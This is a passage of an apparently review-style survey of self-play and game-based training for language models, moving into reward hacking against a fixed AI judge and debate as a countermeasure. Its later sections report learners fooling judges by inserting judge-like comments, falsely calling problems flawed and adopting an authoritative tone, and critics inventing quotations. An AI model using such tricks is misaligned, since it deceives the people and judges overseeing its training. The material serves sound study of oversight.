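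Results on unfamiliar games are harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues trained a specialist on each of the three original games and had the specialists play each other at Pig Dice, in which a player rolls a die repeatedly to collect points but loses that turn's points after rolling a 1. The poker specialist won 91.7 per cent of its games, and the negotiation specialist won 1.1 per cent. The poker specialist's result fits the idea that players learn to weigh risks from poker.

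The same negotiation specialist beat Gemini-2.0-Flash in 98.6 per cent of Pig Dice games. But an instruction-tuned model with no game training beat Gemini in 97.6 per cent, so Gemini must be very bad at this game. Across six games, three used in training and three new, the model trained on all three training games won 59.5 per cent of the time against Gemini, and the instruction-tuned model won 57.6 per cent.

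### Learning a skill or revealing one

Higher exam scores could mean that the games taught the model to reason, or that training brought out abilities the base model already had but seldom used. To support the first explanation, Liu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to look for patterns of reasoning in 290 poker games and 46,792 maths solutions. Late in training, the game-trained model worked through separate cases in 72 per cent of games and 71 per cent of solutions. It calculated expected values in 78 per cent of games but only 28 per cent of solutions.

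These figures show that the trained model reasons in similar ways in both settings, but it may have learned to do so before it played any games. Working through cases is a standard method in maths, and the base model had already been trained on a great deal of maths.

There is good evidence that the base model was failing for simple reasons. Before training, it won less often against Gemini at tic-tac-toe and poker than a random player did. Its games lasted 1.7 moves on average. A win at tic-tac-toe takes at least five moves, so many of the games probably ended because the model didn't produce a legal move. By the end of training, the average was 9.6 moves.

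Learning to give a usable answer would also help in an exam. *STRATAGEM* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) includes the prompts for a later version of the experiment. Both the game and maths prompts include instructions to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box. A model that learns to follow these instructions in poker will probably follow them in algebra too.

The scores on general questions support the same conclusion. SPIRAL raised Octothinker's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge in many subjects, from 30.8 to 49.3, although playing tic-tac-toe can't have taught the model law or chemistry. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, the model scored 22.1 per cent before SPIRAL training, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

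Work on spurious rewards gives another reason for caution. In 2025, Rulin Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths problems with rewards unrelated to whether its answers were right. Random rewards raised its score on MATH500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewards based on correct answers. The model already had a habit of reasoning in computer code, which tended to give good answers, and training made it do this more often. Llama models often gained nothing from the same spurious rewards.

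Rewards unrelated to good play can't explain all of SPIRAL's gains, because training against a random opponent also gave the model such rewards, and that training failed. But those games differed from self-play in other ways. A closer test would keep the self-play games and assign the reward to one side by coin toss.

Training on maths problems raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 34.0 to 46.0, a gain of 12.0 points, which is only slightly more than the 10.5 points gained from the games. If the two kinds of training taught different things, their gains should roughly add up when the model is trained on both. Instead, the model reached 46.5 when the games came first and about 48.1 when the maths came first. There may be a limit to how well a model of this size can score, but the simplest explanation is that both kinds of training mostly brought out the same abilities.

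The game results also contain little information. Training used 400 steps of 128 samples each. Even if every sample was a whole game, a win, loss or draw carries at most 1.6 bits, so the results total at most about 10 kilobytes. That is enough to favour one existing way of answering over another, but not much for building a new skill from nothing.

The small improvement that remains could reflect a real skill. Training on games added about 2 points to the score of a model already trained on maths, and 1.4 points to that of the distilled reasoning model. Liu and colleagues claim a 2-point improvement for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, but the eight scores they list average 74.3 before training and 75.3 after, a gain of 1 point. These gains matter most for judging transfer because the models could already answer exam questions. But they are small enough that a few lucky answers could account for much of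 them.

### A second run of SPIRAL

When Feng and colleagues ran SPIRAL with its official code, Qwen3-4B-Base's average over the same eight tests rose from 33.1 to 37.5, a gain of 4.4 points instead of 10.5. Half of this gain came from Minerva Math, where the score rose from 24.3 to 42.3. The score on AMC-23, a set of problems from a school competition, fell from 50 to 45.

The second run used less training than the first. Feng and colleagues report about 30 GPU-hours on older hardware, while the original took about 200 GPU-hours (25 hours on eight GPUs). Shorter training could explain a smaller gain. Their scores on the small competition sets also appear to come from single attempts at each problem, whereas Liu and colleagues averaged 32 attempts. The second run therefore confirms that the games help this model but leaves the size of the effect uncertain.

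### Rewarding the way a model reasons

Feng and colleagues think SPIRAL's reward is the main obstacle to transfer. Suppose two players win at poker, one because it remembers that a king beats a queen and the other because it lists the possible cases and compares their expected values. Both get a reward of 1, although only the second method is useful in maths.

Their method, also called STRATAGEM, asks GPT-4 to grade the reasoning in a sample of the games. It then changes SPIRAL's advantage $A$ to

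$$A_{\text{mod}} = A\,\varphi + 0.2\,\psi.$$

The first grade, $\varphi$, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the reasoning would make sense outside the game. It combines scores for abstract concepts, clear structure and the use of general principles. The second grade, $\psi$, runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the reasoning deepens during the game, adapts to the opponent and builds on earlier conclusions.

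For example, a win with an advantage of 0.8 counts as 1.0 if both grades are 1, but as 0 if both are 0. Losses make $\varphi$ harder to justify, because it then penalises abstract reasoning more than game-specific reasoning. If $\psi$ is 0, a loss with an advantage of −1.2 counts as −1.2 if the reasoning was fully abstract and as 0 if it depended entirely on the game. So $\varphi$ favours abstraction only if abstract players win more often than their baseline predicts.

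STRATAGEM averaged 43.3 over the eight tests, compared with 37.5 for the second run of SPIRAL. With $\varphi$ alone, the average was 40.8. Five people also rated how abstract each model's game reasoning was, using 50 samples per model, and gave STRATAGEM 4.06 out of 5 compared with 3.24 for SPIRAL. Despite the problem with losses, $\varphi$ alone raised this rating to 3.82.

Some of the lead may be due to luck or selection. On the 2024 AIME, a 30-problem competition, STRATAGEM's score of 20 per cent is six correct answers and SPIRAL's 10 per cent is three. Feng and colleagues also compared several weights for $\psi$ on these same tests, and the one they used, 0.2, scored best overall.

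STRATAGEM also loses part of the appeal of self-play, because the learner now relies on a stronger model to grade its reasoning. GPT-4, Claude and Gemini largely agreed on the grades, but that doesn't show that the grades predict success in maths. One could test this by giving the games random grades with the same average, or by training without games and rewarding reasoning that GPT-4 grades highly.

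### Combining games with maths

In *GIFT*, Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on maths together with three kinds of game: matrix games, in which a player chooses a move from a table of payoffs; tic-tac-toe; and Who's the Spy, in which players talk to work out who has been given a different secret word. The opponent was always Qwen3-14B, so this was not self-play. The table shows the average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four tests outside the training tasks.

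| Training | Average |
|---|---|
| None | 53.4 |
| Maths only | 52.5 |
| Tic-tac-toe only | 56.3 |
| Maths and all three games, mixed | 53.0 |
| Maths and all three games, one task at a time | 57.4 |

Lyu and colleagues report an average of 42.0 for maths-only training, but the four scores they list for it average 52.5. Using the lower figure would make the benefit of adding games look three times as large. The comparison with the untrained model is more informative. Training on maths made the model slightly worse on these tests, while training on tic-tac-toe alone improved it by almost 3 points.

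That improvement also shows that a fixed opponent can be useful. Training may have worked here, unlike in SPIRAL's failed attempts, because this model scored 40 per cent at tic-tac-toe before training, so its results varied from the beginning. SPIRAL's learner began by losing every game to Gemini.

Adding the games to the same training batches as the maths hardly helped. It worked much better to update the model on one task at a time. With two tasks, gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$ and a step size $\eta$, the two successive updates give

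$$\theta' \approx \theta - \eta\,(g_1 + g_2) + \eta^2 H_2\, g_1,$$

where $H_2$ contains the second derivatives of the second task's loss. The last term appears because the first update has already changed the model when the second begins. Averaged over both possible orders, it equals $\tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\nabla(g_1 \cdot g_2)$, which moves the model towards parameters where an update for one task also helps the other.

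This argument assumes that the task order varies, but the method cycles through the tasks in a fixed order. The extra term is also tiny when $\eta$ is small. A simpler explanation may be enough. The tasks' updates differ in size and noise, and separate updates keep one task from dominating another.

### When training on one game harms another

An average over several tests can hide losses on some of them. In *Gym-V*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) measured transfer between individual tasks by training a model on one and testing it on the others. Their tasks present the state as an image, and those in the table below have a single player, so the results don't cover competition. They show how narrow the benefits of training on a game can be. In FrozenLake, the player crosses a grid without falling into holes, and in Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets. The table gives scores multiplied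 by 100, some of which include penalties.

| Trained on | FrozenLake | 2048 | Minesweeper | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 5.5 |
| FrozenLake | 97.7 | −2.5 | 7.6 | 14.1 |
| 2048 | 26.0 | 6.2 | 4.8 | 12.5 |
| Minesweeper | 45.3 | 1.2 | 42.4 | 15.1 |
| Sokoban | 35.7 | 1.1 | 6.2 | 31.8 |

Eleven of the twelve transfers between different games were positive, but most were small compared with the gain from training directly on the target game. In the twelfth, training on FrozenLake lowered the model's score at 2048, a game about sliding and merging numbered tiles. Meng and colleagues suggest that the model learned to make cautious local moves in FrozenLake, which is a bad approach to 2048.

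They repeated the test with six categories of single-step puzzle. Training on geometry lowered the score on combinatorial puzzles by 3.4 points, perhaps because many geometry tasks only require reading a quantity off a picture. Training on combinatorial puzzles raised the logic score by 9.9 points, slightly more than training on logic itself did. Training on each of the six categories raised scores in both logic and visual pattern recognition, so part of the gain may again come from something basic, such as giving answers in the right form.

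Momentè, Shopnil and colleagues (2026) found similarly mixed results in games played through conversation, in *Investigating Knowledge Transfer Across Interactive Dialogue Games*. They used imitation rather than reinforcement learning, fine-tuning a separate copy of Qwen3.5-4B for each of 15 roles on successful transcripts from nine games, most of them cooperative. Each copy then played every role, with a larger model as its partner where the game needed one.

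Training on a different game sometimes improved a model's score more than training on the tested game itself. In Codenames, one player gives clues and the other guesses which words they refer to. Training as the guesser raised the score in that role by 22 points out of 100, but training to answer yes-or-no questions in a different game raised it by 50. Transfer could also work in only one direction. Training to give drawing instructions raised a model's score for describing pictures in another game by 20 points, but training on those descriptions lowered its score for giving drawing instructions by 12.9.

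In one role, the player only has to answer "yes" or "no" to a partner who is trying to guess a word. All 15 kinds of training raised the score in this role by 77 to 90 points. Such different games can hardly all have taught the same reasoning skill, so the untrained model must have been making a mistake that training on almost any game transcripts would correct.

Momentè and colleagues also checked whether comparing how training changed the networks' weights could predict transfer. Training on the two roles of one game changed the weights in similar ways, but training on one role didn't necessarily improve performance in the other. In Taboo, where one player describes a word and the other guesses it, training on either role lowered the score in the other by about 13 points. For now, the only reliable way to tell whether one game helps with another is to train on the first and test on the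 second. These results come from one small model and about 20 test games per role, so a single game can account for a difference of 5 points.

### Bargaining for a shared gain

SPIRAL's negotiation game is zero-sum, so a trade that benefits both players can't earn both of them a reward. In real bargaining, both sides can usually gain, and self-play has no general guarantee of working in such settings. Austen Liao, Nicholas Tomlin and Dan Klein tested self-play in 2024 on Deal or No Deal, a game in which two players with different private values divide a set of objects. They could make the game cooperative, competitive or something in between by changing the reward.

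In each round of training, the model played many games against itself and was then fine-tuned on the better-scoring conversations, without policy gradients. Its scores rose by a factor of 14 to 17 in self-play and 2.5 to 6 with human partners, so the improvement didn't depend entirely on private conventions between copies of the model.

This result is more encouraging than the first cross-play results in Hanabi, probably because the language model had learned from human text before it began to bargain and so already shared most of its conventions with people. But the score rose fourteenfold, so the untrained model scored at most a fourteenth of the maximum, and much of what it learned may have been how to reach a valid deal at all. The experiment also tested transfer to new partners in the same game, which is different from transfer between tasks, such as from poker to maths.

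### Models that set their own problems

A model can train directly on maths problems it invents, rather than on a board game that may not help with maths. In proposer-and-solver training, one copy of the model writes problems and another tries to solve them. This resembles unsupervised environment design, except that the model generates written problems instead of environments such as mazes.

The solver usually attempts each problem several times, and the simplest competitive reward for the proposer is $1-p$, where $p$ is the fraction of attempts that are correct. Language Self-Play, which researchers at Meta introduced in 2025, similarly gives the proposer a higher reward when a separate reward model gives the solver's answers low scores. But no solver can correctly answer a nonsensical question, so the proposer can earn a high reward without asking anything useful. The solver can also learn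 to get high scores from the reward model without answering well. To discourage this, Language Self-Play adds a reward for the quality of the exchange, which the language model itself assesses.

Another option is to reward problems of medium difficulty, for example with

$$r_{\text{proposer}} = p\,(1-p),$$

which is 0 if the solver always fails or always succeeds and highest at $p = 0.5$. This suits group-relative training, where the solver learns nothing if all its attempts get the same reward. But a proposer can also reach 0.5 by asking for a fact that the solver can only guess, such as whether a hidden coin shows heads. The solver never improves at such questions, so they keep earning the maximum. And if the proposer supplies the answer key, a mistake in the key punishes the solver for being right.

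Checking answers against an outside source removes the last problem. In Absolute Zero, a 2025 method, the proposer writes short programs and a computer runs them, so the solver's predicted output can be checked against the actual output. SPICE, which SPIRAL co-author Bo Liu introduced with other colleagues later that year, gives the proposer documents from a large collection. The proposer uses a document to write a question and its answer, and the solver has to answer without seeing the document. The proposer earns the most reward for questions that the solver gets right about half the time. The researchers reported average gains of about 9 points in maths and 10 in general reasoning.

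The documents also add information from outside the model. Without them, both copies have the same information, and the proposer may soon run out of new problems that it can also mark correctly. But a question with a correct answer can still be useless for training. If a document mentions that a meeting took place on a Tuesday, the proposer can generate a question with Tuesday and Thursday as the options. The solver guesses correctly half the time, so the proposer earns its full reward for a question that teaches the solver nothing it could use elsewhere.

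## Training against a judge weaker than the learner

No rule can determine whether a summary is fair or a research plan is sensible, so the reward for such tasks has to come from a judge. People are too slow to grade attempts that run to millions of tokens, so developers often use a language model instead. The judge may be older than the model it is training, and that model can then become more capable than the judge.

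### Rewards learned from comparisons

A judge can often say which of two attempts is better without being able to give either a score. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, turns such comparisons into a reward function. It usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. If $R_i(\tau)$ is agent $i$'s total reward from episode $\tau$, the model gives the probability that the judge prefers $\tau$ to another episode $\tau'$ on that agent's behalf:

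$$P_i(\tau \succ \tau') = \frac{e^{R_i(\tau)}}{e^{R_i(\tau)} + e^{R_i(\tau')}}$$

The probability that the judge prefers $\tau$ is 50 per cent if the two episodes have equal rewards, 73 per cent if $\tau$'s reward is higher by 1 and 95 per cent if it is higher by 3. The Elo formula is the same model on another scale, with players in place of episodes. A program adjusts a reward network to make the judge's actual choices as likely as possible under this model, and the agents then train on the network's output.

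Each comparison covers a whole episode, so the reward network has its own credit assignment problem. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found that such networks tend to put the reward on a few steps, because this fits the comparisons as well as spreading it evenly does. They penalised sudden changes in reward between neighbouring steps, so that the agents get feedback throughout the episode.

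### What comparisons of good play leave out

With several agents, even unlimited comparisons can fail to identify an equilibrium if all the comparisons come from good joint play. Zhang and colleagues show this with two small games. In both, Ann chooses up or down, Ben chooses left or right, and Ben wants to minimize Ann's payoff.

| Ann | Ben | Ann's payoff in game 1 | Ann's payoff in game 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
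| Up | Left | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Up | Right | 1 | 0 |
| Down | Left | 0 | 1 |
| Down | Right | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In game 1 the equilibrium is up and left, and in game 2 it is down and right. Suppose the judge compares only these two outcomes. Both pay 0.5 in both games, so the judge has no preference and the data look the same in both games. If the players settle on up and left but are in game 2, each could gain 0.5 by switching alone. Randomising doesn't solve the problem, because whatever the players do, their possible gains from switching alone add up to 1 across the two games, so in at least one game they total 0.5 or more.

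Comparing up-left with up-right would distinguish the games, because only Ben's action differs. Zhang and colleagues prove that it is enough for the data to cover an equilibrium and every departure from it by one player alone, a condition called unilateral coverage. A single agent needs data covering only its best policy, because it can treat every unfamiliar action as bad and still do well. In a game, however, the players must know what an unfamiliar action would earn to tell whether someone would switch to it.

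Zhang and colleagues tested this in Overcooked with a simulated judge that followed the Bradley-Terry model. They kept the number of episodes at 960 and varied the players.

| Who played in the recorded episodes | Return after training |
|---|---|
| Experts only | 3.4 |
| Experts and random players, 3 to 1 | 35.3 |
| Experts, experts with a weaker partner, and random players, 2 to 1 to 1 | 221.8 |
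| These three and pairs of weaker players, in equal parts | 238.9 |

Experts all deliver plenty of soup, so comparisons among them contain little information about what soup is worth. Adding episodes in which only one cook was weak helped far more than adding random play alone, as the theory predicts. The runs in the second row varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 55. In an easier task, where agents spread out to cover landmarks, all four datasets gave about the same result.

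Another remedy is to keep collecting comparisons during training. The method in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference* (2026) draws episodes from the current policy, so the data include new situations as the agents reach them. Narrow data also give less protection against false comparisons. In *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026) suppose an attacker changes a fraction $\epsilon$ of the data. Their bound on what players could gain by deviating grows roughly in proportion to $\epsilon$ if the data cover every relevant direction, but in proportion to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ under unilateral coverage. At $\epsilon = 0.01$, ignoring the other factors in the bounds, these terms are 0.01 and 0.1 respectively.

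Agents that learn from recorded comparisons also have to stay close to the recordings. Zhang and colleagues penalised actions that were rare in the data. Agents trained on the most varied Overcooked dataset scored 0 without this penalty and 240 with a strong penalty. The unpenalised agents had presumably moved into situations where the data did not support their estimates. A judge that can grade new attempts on demand fills such gaps, but it can still grade those attempts wrongly.

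### How a learner exploits a fixed judge

Suppose a learner solves 70 per cent of its maths problems, and the judge accepts 90 per cent of right answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones. The learner's average reward is 0.72. If it learned to solve half of the remaining problems, its reward would rise to 0.81. If it instead learned a confident manner that made the judge accept 95 per cent of right and wrong answers alike, its reward would rise to 0.95. The confident manner may also be easier to learn. Right and wrong answers would then earn the same average reward, so nothing in the reward would stop the learner's maths from getting worse.

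Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) observed this pattern in training in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model serves as the judge. Their learner was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed frozen. They chose maths problems similar to those in the AIME competition because a program can check the answers. They used the true answers only to monitor training, not in the judge's reward. The judge could solve 66.7 per cent of the validation problems. The learner started slightly below that and soon overtook it.

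To follow the judge's reliability, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient:

$$\text{MCC} = (a - b)\,\sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{q\,(1-q)}}$$

Here $a$ is the share of right answers the judge accepts, and $b$ is the share of wrong answers it accepts. $p$ is the share of all answers that are right, and $q$ is the share of all answers that the judge accepts. The coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. In the example above, it falls from 0.61 to 0 when the learner adopts the confident manner.

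When the learner trained against the judge alone, its reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked and then fell, and the judge's MCC declined steadily. The learner had begun to insert comments written to look like the judge's. These appeared in about 90 per cent of its answers 30 per cent of the way through training, and in almost all by 60 per cent. The learner also claimed that problems were flawed and wrote in an authoritative tone. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, although its weights had not changed.

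In the blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which has the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that a single learner hacked the judge in every set-up they tried. They suspect that strong enough optimisation will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something in the training prevents it.

Kenton and colleagues tried showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one, but the learner hacked the judge faster than before, because the judge's preferences depended on more than correctness. Asking the learner to write short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy and made accuracy fall faster afterward.

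### Debate as a constant-sum game

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, which adds an opponent that benefits from exposing such tricks. In Kenton and colleagues' version, a generator answers a question, a critic argues against it, and a judge decides whether the answer is correct. The judge votes eight times. The generator's reward $r$ is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's is $1-r$.

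The two rewards always sum to 1, so this is a constant-sum game. Subtracting 0.5 from each would make it zero-sum without changing either player's best response, and the players can learn by self-play as in other zero-sum games. But a player wins a debate by persuading the judge, so the answers can still be false at an equilibrium, where neither player could persuade the judge more often by changing only its own strategy.

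Debate therefore depends on the assumption that true criticism is easier to defend than false criticism. Irving and colleagues state this as the premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Suppose the critic's objections reduce the judge's acceptance rate from 95 to 40 per cent for wrong answers, but only from 95 to 85 per cent for right ones. A right answer is then worth 0.45 more than a wrong one, so the generator has a reason to get the maths right. If false objections worked as well as true ones, the judge would accept 40 per cent of both right and wrong answers, and the difference would be zero again.

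The critic doesn't need to be honest for this to work, provided that right answers still earn more reward than wrong ones. After training, Brown-Cohen and Kenton keep only the generator's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. They compare the critic to a motivated defence attorney, who argues one side as strongly as possible.

### Early experiments with hidden stories

Much of the early evidence came from reading comprehension. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about this research, describes experiments in which the debaters have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and the judge has not. The debaters can show the judge verified quotations. Each question has two possible answers, so a random guess is right half the time. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which one adviser argues for an answer that has a 50 per cent chance of being wrong. Consultancy stands in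 for RLHF, where a judge hears only one side.

In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy in this setting, and that judges did better when the debaters were more persuasive. They selected among the debaters' arguments but didn't train the debaters. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael reported that training debaters by self-play made the judge more accurate. Earlier attempts to train debaters had not achieved a significant improvement.

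When the judge cannot read the story, a quotation from it gives the judge a fact it could not have worked out. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that debate has a smaller advantage when the judge can read the passage too. Some of the early gains may therefore have come from finding evidence rather than checking arguments. Kenton et al. (2024) found only small or mixed gains on tasks such as maths and code, where the judge could see everything the debaters saw.

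### Training a generator and a critic

In Kenton and colleagues' 2026 experiment, the judge could see both the problem and the answer, and the debaters trained throughout. One network played both roles with different prompts. It reasoned privately before each turn, and the judge and the other player saw only the text that followed. The training program kept a debate up to a randomly chosen turn, sampled several versions of that turn and compared their rewards, much as C3 does for teams.

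| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on validation problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate raised the peak by 2.1 percentage points, about 45 per cent of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the true answers. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87 per cent probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because they counted several attempts at the same problem as independent. The comparison also rests on only three training runs without a critic, four with a critic and one with the true answers.

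The difference after the peak is more important. With a critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its highest value instead of falling. This is useful even if the peak is barely higher, because someone training a model on a task without known answers cannot see when accuracy peaks and so does not know when to stop.

The generator trained by debate did not show the same tricks as the one trained without a critic, although it still skipped steps and sometimes called a problem flawed. The critic identified real gaps in the reasoning, but it also objected to wording, such as whether a problem involved real or complex numbers. Its prompt included an instruction to confirm correct answers, but it received reward only for votes against the generator. It conceded often early in training but rarely by the end.

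A steady win rate in self-play can hide progress, so Kenton and colleagues paired generators and critics from different points in training. The generator seemed to improve during the first 40 per cent of training and the critic during the first 25 per cent. They saw no clear cycles, but they only compared versions within about 5 per cent of training, so they could have missed a slower cycle.

The critic also had to keep learning. In preliminary experiments with a frozen critic, debate did no better than the judge alone. Training the critic meant that debate took longer to reach its peak accuracy, because only half of each batch trained the generator and Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate by a factor of four to keep the two players stable.

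They also told the generator to give wrong answers. It did so at first, but training overrode the instruction, and accuracy reached about its usual peak with or without a critic, probably because right answers won votes more easily. This is a mild test, however, because a harmful goal learned in earlier training might be harder to remove than an instruction in a prompt.

### A weaker judge and a third turn

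Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words. This judge could hardly solve the problems itself and had to rely on what the players wrote. The generator hacked it faster. Adding a critic slowed the decline in the judge's MCC, and adding a third turn, in which the generator replied to the critic, slowed it further. Validation accuracy followed the same order.

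With the third turn, the weakened judge led to almost the same accuracy as the standard judge with two turns. In preliminary experiments, a third turn did not help the standard judge, probably because two turns already kept it reliable.

The debate transcripts were less encouraging than the accuracy. With the weakened judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the generator had misread the question. In its reply, the generator used capital letters and accused the critic of misconduct. Yet the judge paid more attention to mathematical detail with the third turn than without it. Kenton and colleagues treat this as tentative support for longer debates, but say the players did not behave as they had hoped in the later turns.

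### Critics that hack the judge

All these debate results depend on limiting the critic to 50, 100 or 150 words. In preliminary experiments without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long texts. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that the generator's accuracy then collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads players to hack the judge unless the designer restricts them.

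A word limit also restricts honest criticism, because a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error to a judge that cannot find it alone. Even with the limit, the critic has the advantage of reading the answer before it writes, while the generator has to prepare for every objection.

Kenton and colleagues investigated what held the critic back by training it against a frozen generator, with rewards based on the true answers. The critic learned to tell right answers from wrong ones when it was rewarded for its own verdict, but improved only slowly when it was rewarded for getting the judge to reach the right verdict. It could therefore recognise errors but had trouble communicating them to the judge, whose verdicts may have been too noisy or too hard to change.

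A generator can still improve when the critic hacks the judge. Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with concurrent research on an easier maths dataset, where the critic increasingly misled the judge with spurious objections but the generator's accuracy still rose. This can happen if the objections make the judge accept fewer answers of both kinds, right and wrong. Suppose they reduce the share of right answers that the judge accepts from 90 to 40 per cent, and the share of wrong answers from 30 to 10. If 70 per cent of answers are right, the judge's verdicts are now correct 55 per cent of the time instead of 84. But the expected reward for a right answer is still 0.3 higher than for a wrong one. The generator learns from that difference, because a baseline removes the loss of reward that right and wrong answers share.

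### Judged and verifiable rewards

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a reward that a program can check. As expected, it gave the best accuracy in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, but it also had the largest gap between training and validation reward. The gap was much smaller when the reward came from a judge, with or without a critic.

Kenton and colleagues repeated the experiment with a fifth of the training problems. The generalisation gap widened a lot for RLVR but only a little for training with the judge alone. They suggest that a trick for fooling the judge works on nearly any question, while a mathematical skill helps only with some. Reward hacking may therefore transfer to new problems better than the skill the reward was meant to teach, and a few hackable problems in a training set could lead to hacking on many others. If so, a small generalisation gap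 is a poor reason to trust a judge's reward.

This explanation is probably incomplete, because the gap was also small with debate, where the generator did not develop the same tricks. Kenton and colleagues say they don't yet understand the difference.

RLVR also rewards flawed reasoning that happens to reach the right answer, because its program checks only the final answer. The judge had a related difficulty because it was told to decide whether the final answer was correct. If it found a false step, it still had to work out whether the answer was wrong, which can be as hard as solving the problem. Debate should help more when one error invalidates the whole argument, as in a proof. On questions of taste or value, which have no definite answer, a judge may find it harder to tell a sound argument from a merely plausible one.

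### Critics without training

Elasky and colleagues studied when a critic helps a judge, without training any of the models. A proposer wrote a solution to a programming problem or an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, which requires inferring a rule from coloured grids. A critic then agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

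They measured the judge's macro-F1. The F1 score for "correct" verdicts combines how often those verdicts are right with the share of correct solutions the judge accepts. Macro-F1 averages this with the same score for "incorrect" verdicts, so a judge can't do well by accepting everything. The table also shows how many problems the debater and the judge could each solve alone.

| Task | Debater and judge | Solved alone: debater | Solved alone: judge | Change in macro-F1 with a critic |
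|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

The critic helped in three pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. Elasky and colleagues found that in the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic and judge were about equally good at this, and once a critic had spoken, the judge checked much less and tended to summarise the objection instead. The size of the debater's lead in solving problems doesn't explain the difference, since the lead was 8.5 and 8.7 percentage points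 in the first two rows, yet only the first judge benefited.

The benefit came mostly from the judge rejecting more wrong solutions. In the successful pairings, the share of wrong solutions the judge accepted fell by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right solutions it rejected hardly changed. This matters for training because accepting a wrong answer reinforces it.

Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and Elasky and colleagues present theirs as a hypothesis. The gain in the first row also depended on the prompt, falling to 7.3 points with a simpler one. Further rounds of argument produced no measurable gain. A third turn did help Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge, but their critics had trained to mislead the judge, so the generator had more to correct.

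### People and models as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested people as well as models as judges. The judges chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technological development, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. The table gives accuracy before and after the debate for people and for models that had no instructions about what to believe.

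| Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma are statistically significant. The results for models are therefore mixed, and the paper's title overstates them. Most of the models were also more accurate than people, even after the people had read the debate.

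People who heard from a single adviser (consultancy) did not improve, going from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent accuracy. But they began about 10 percentage points higher than those who read debates. The debate group's final score was 8.9 points higher than the consultancy group's. Judging from the percentages, the groups probably had about 92 and 80 people, which would make that lead only about 1.2 standard errors. The evidence that the debate group improved is stronger than the evidence that debate leaves people more accurate than consultancy does.

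Carro and colleagues also had panels of model judges discuss a debate after giving each judge a true or false belief about the topic. In panels of three copies of the same model, the only judge given the right answer abandoned it 25.8 per cent of the time, while the only judge given the wrong answer abandoned it 17.7 per cent of the time. In panels of different models, the lone judge with the wrong answer abandoned it more often. They say this could challenge Irving and colleagues' premise about lies. The evidence is indirect because the judges were persuading one another and following instructions about what to believe.

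### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in several ways at once, which makes their scores hard to compare directly.

| Experiment | Task | What the judge lacked | Judge | Did the debaters train? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | Questions about a story | The story | People and models | No |
| Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024 | Questions about a story | The story | Model | Yes |
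| Elasky and colleagues | Code and puzzles | Skill | Models | No |
| Carro and colleagues | Facts about science and technology | Knowledge, for people | People and models | No |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | Maths | Skill | Model | Yes |

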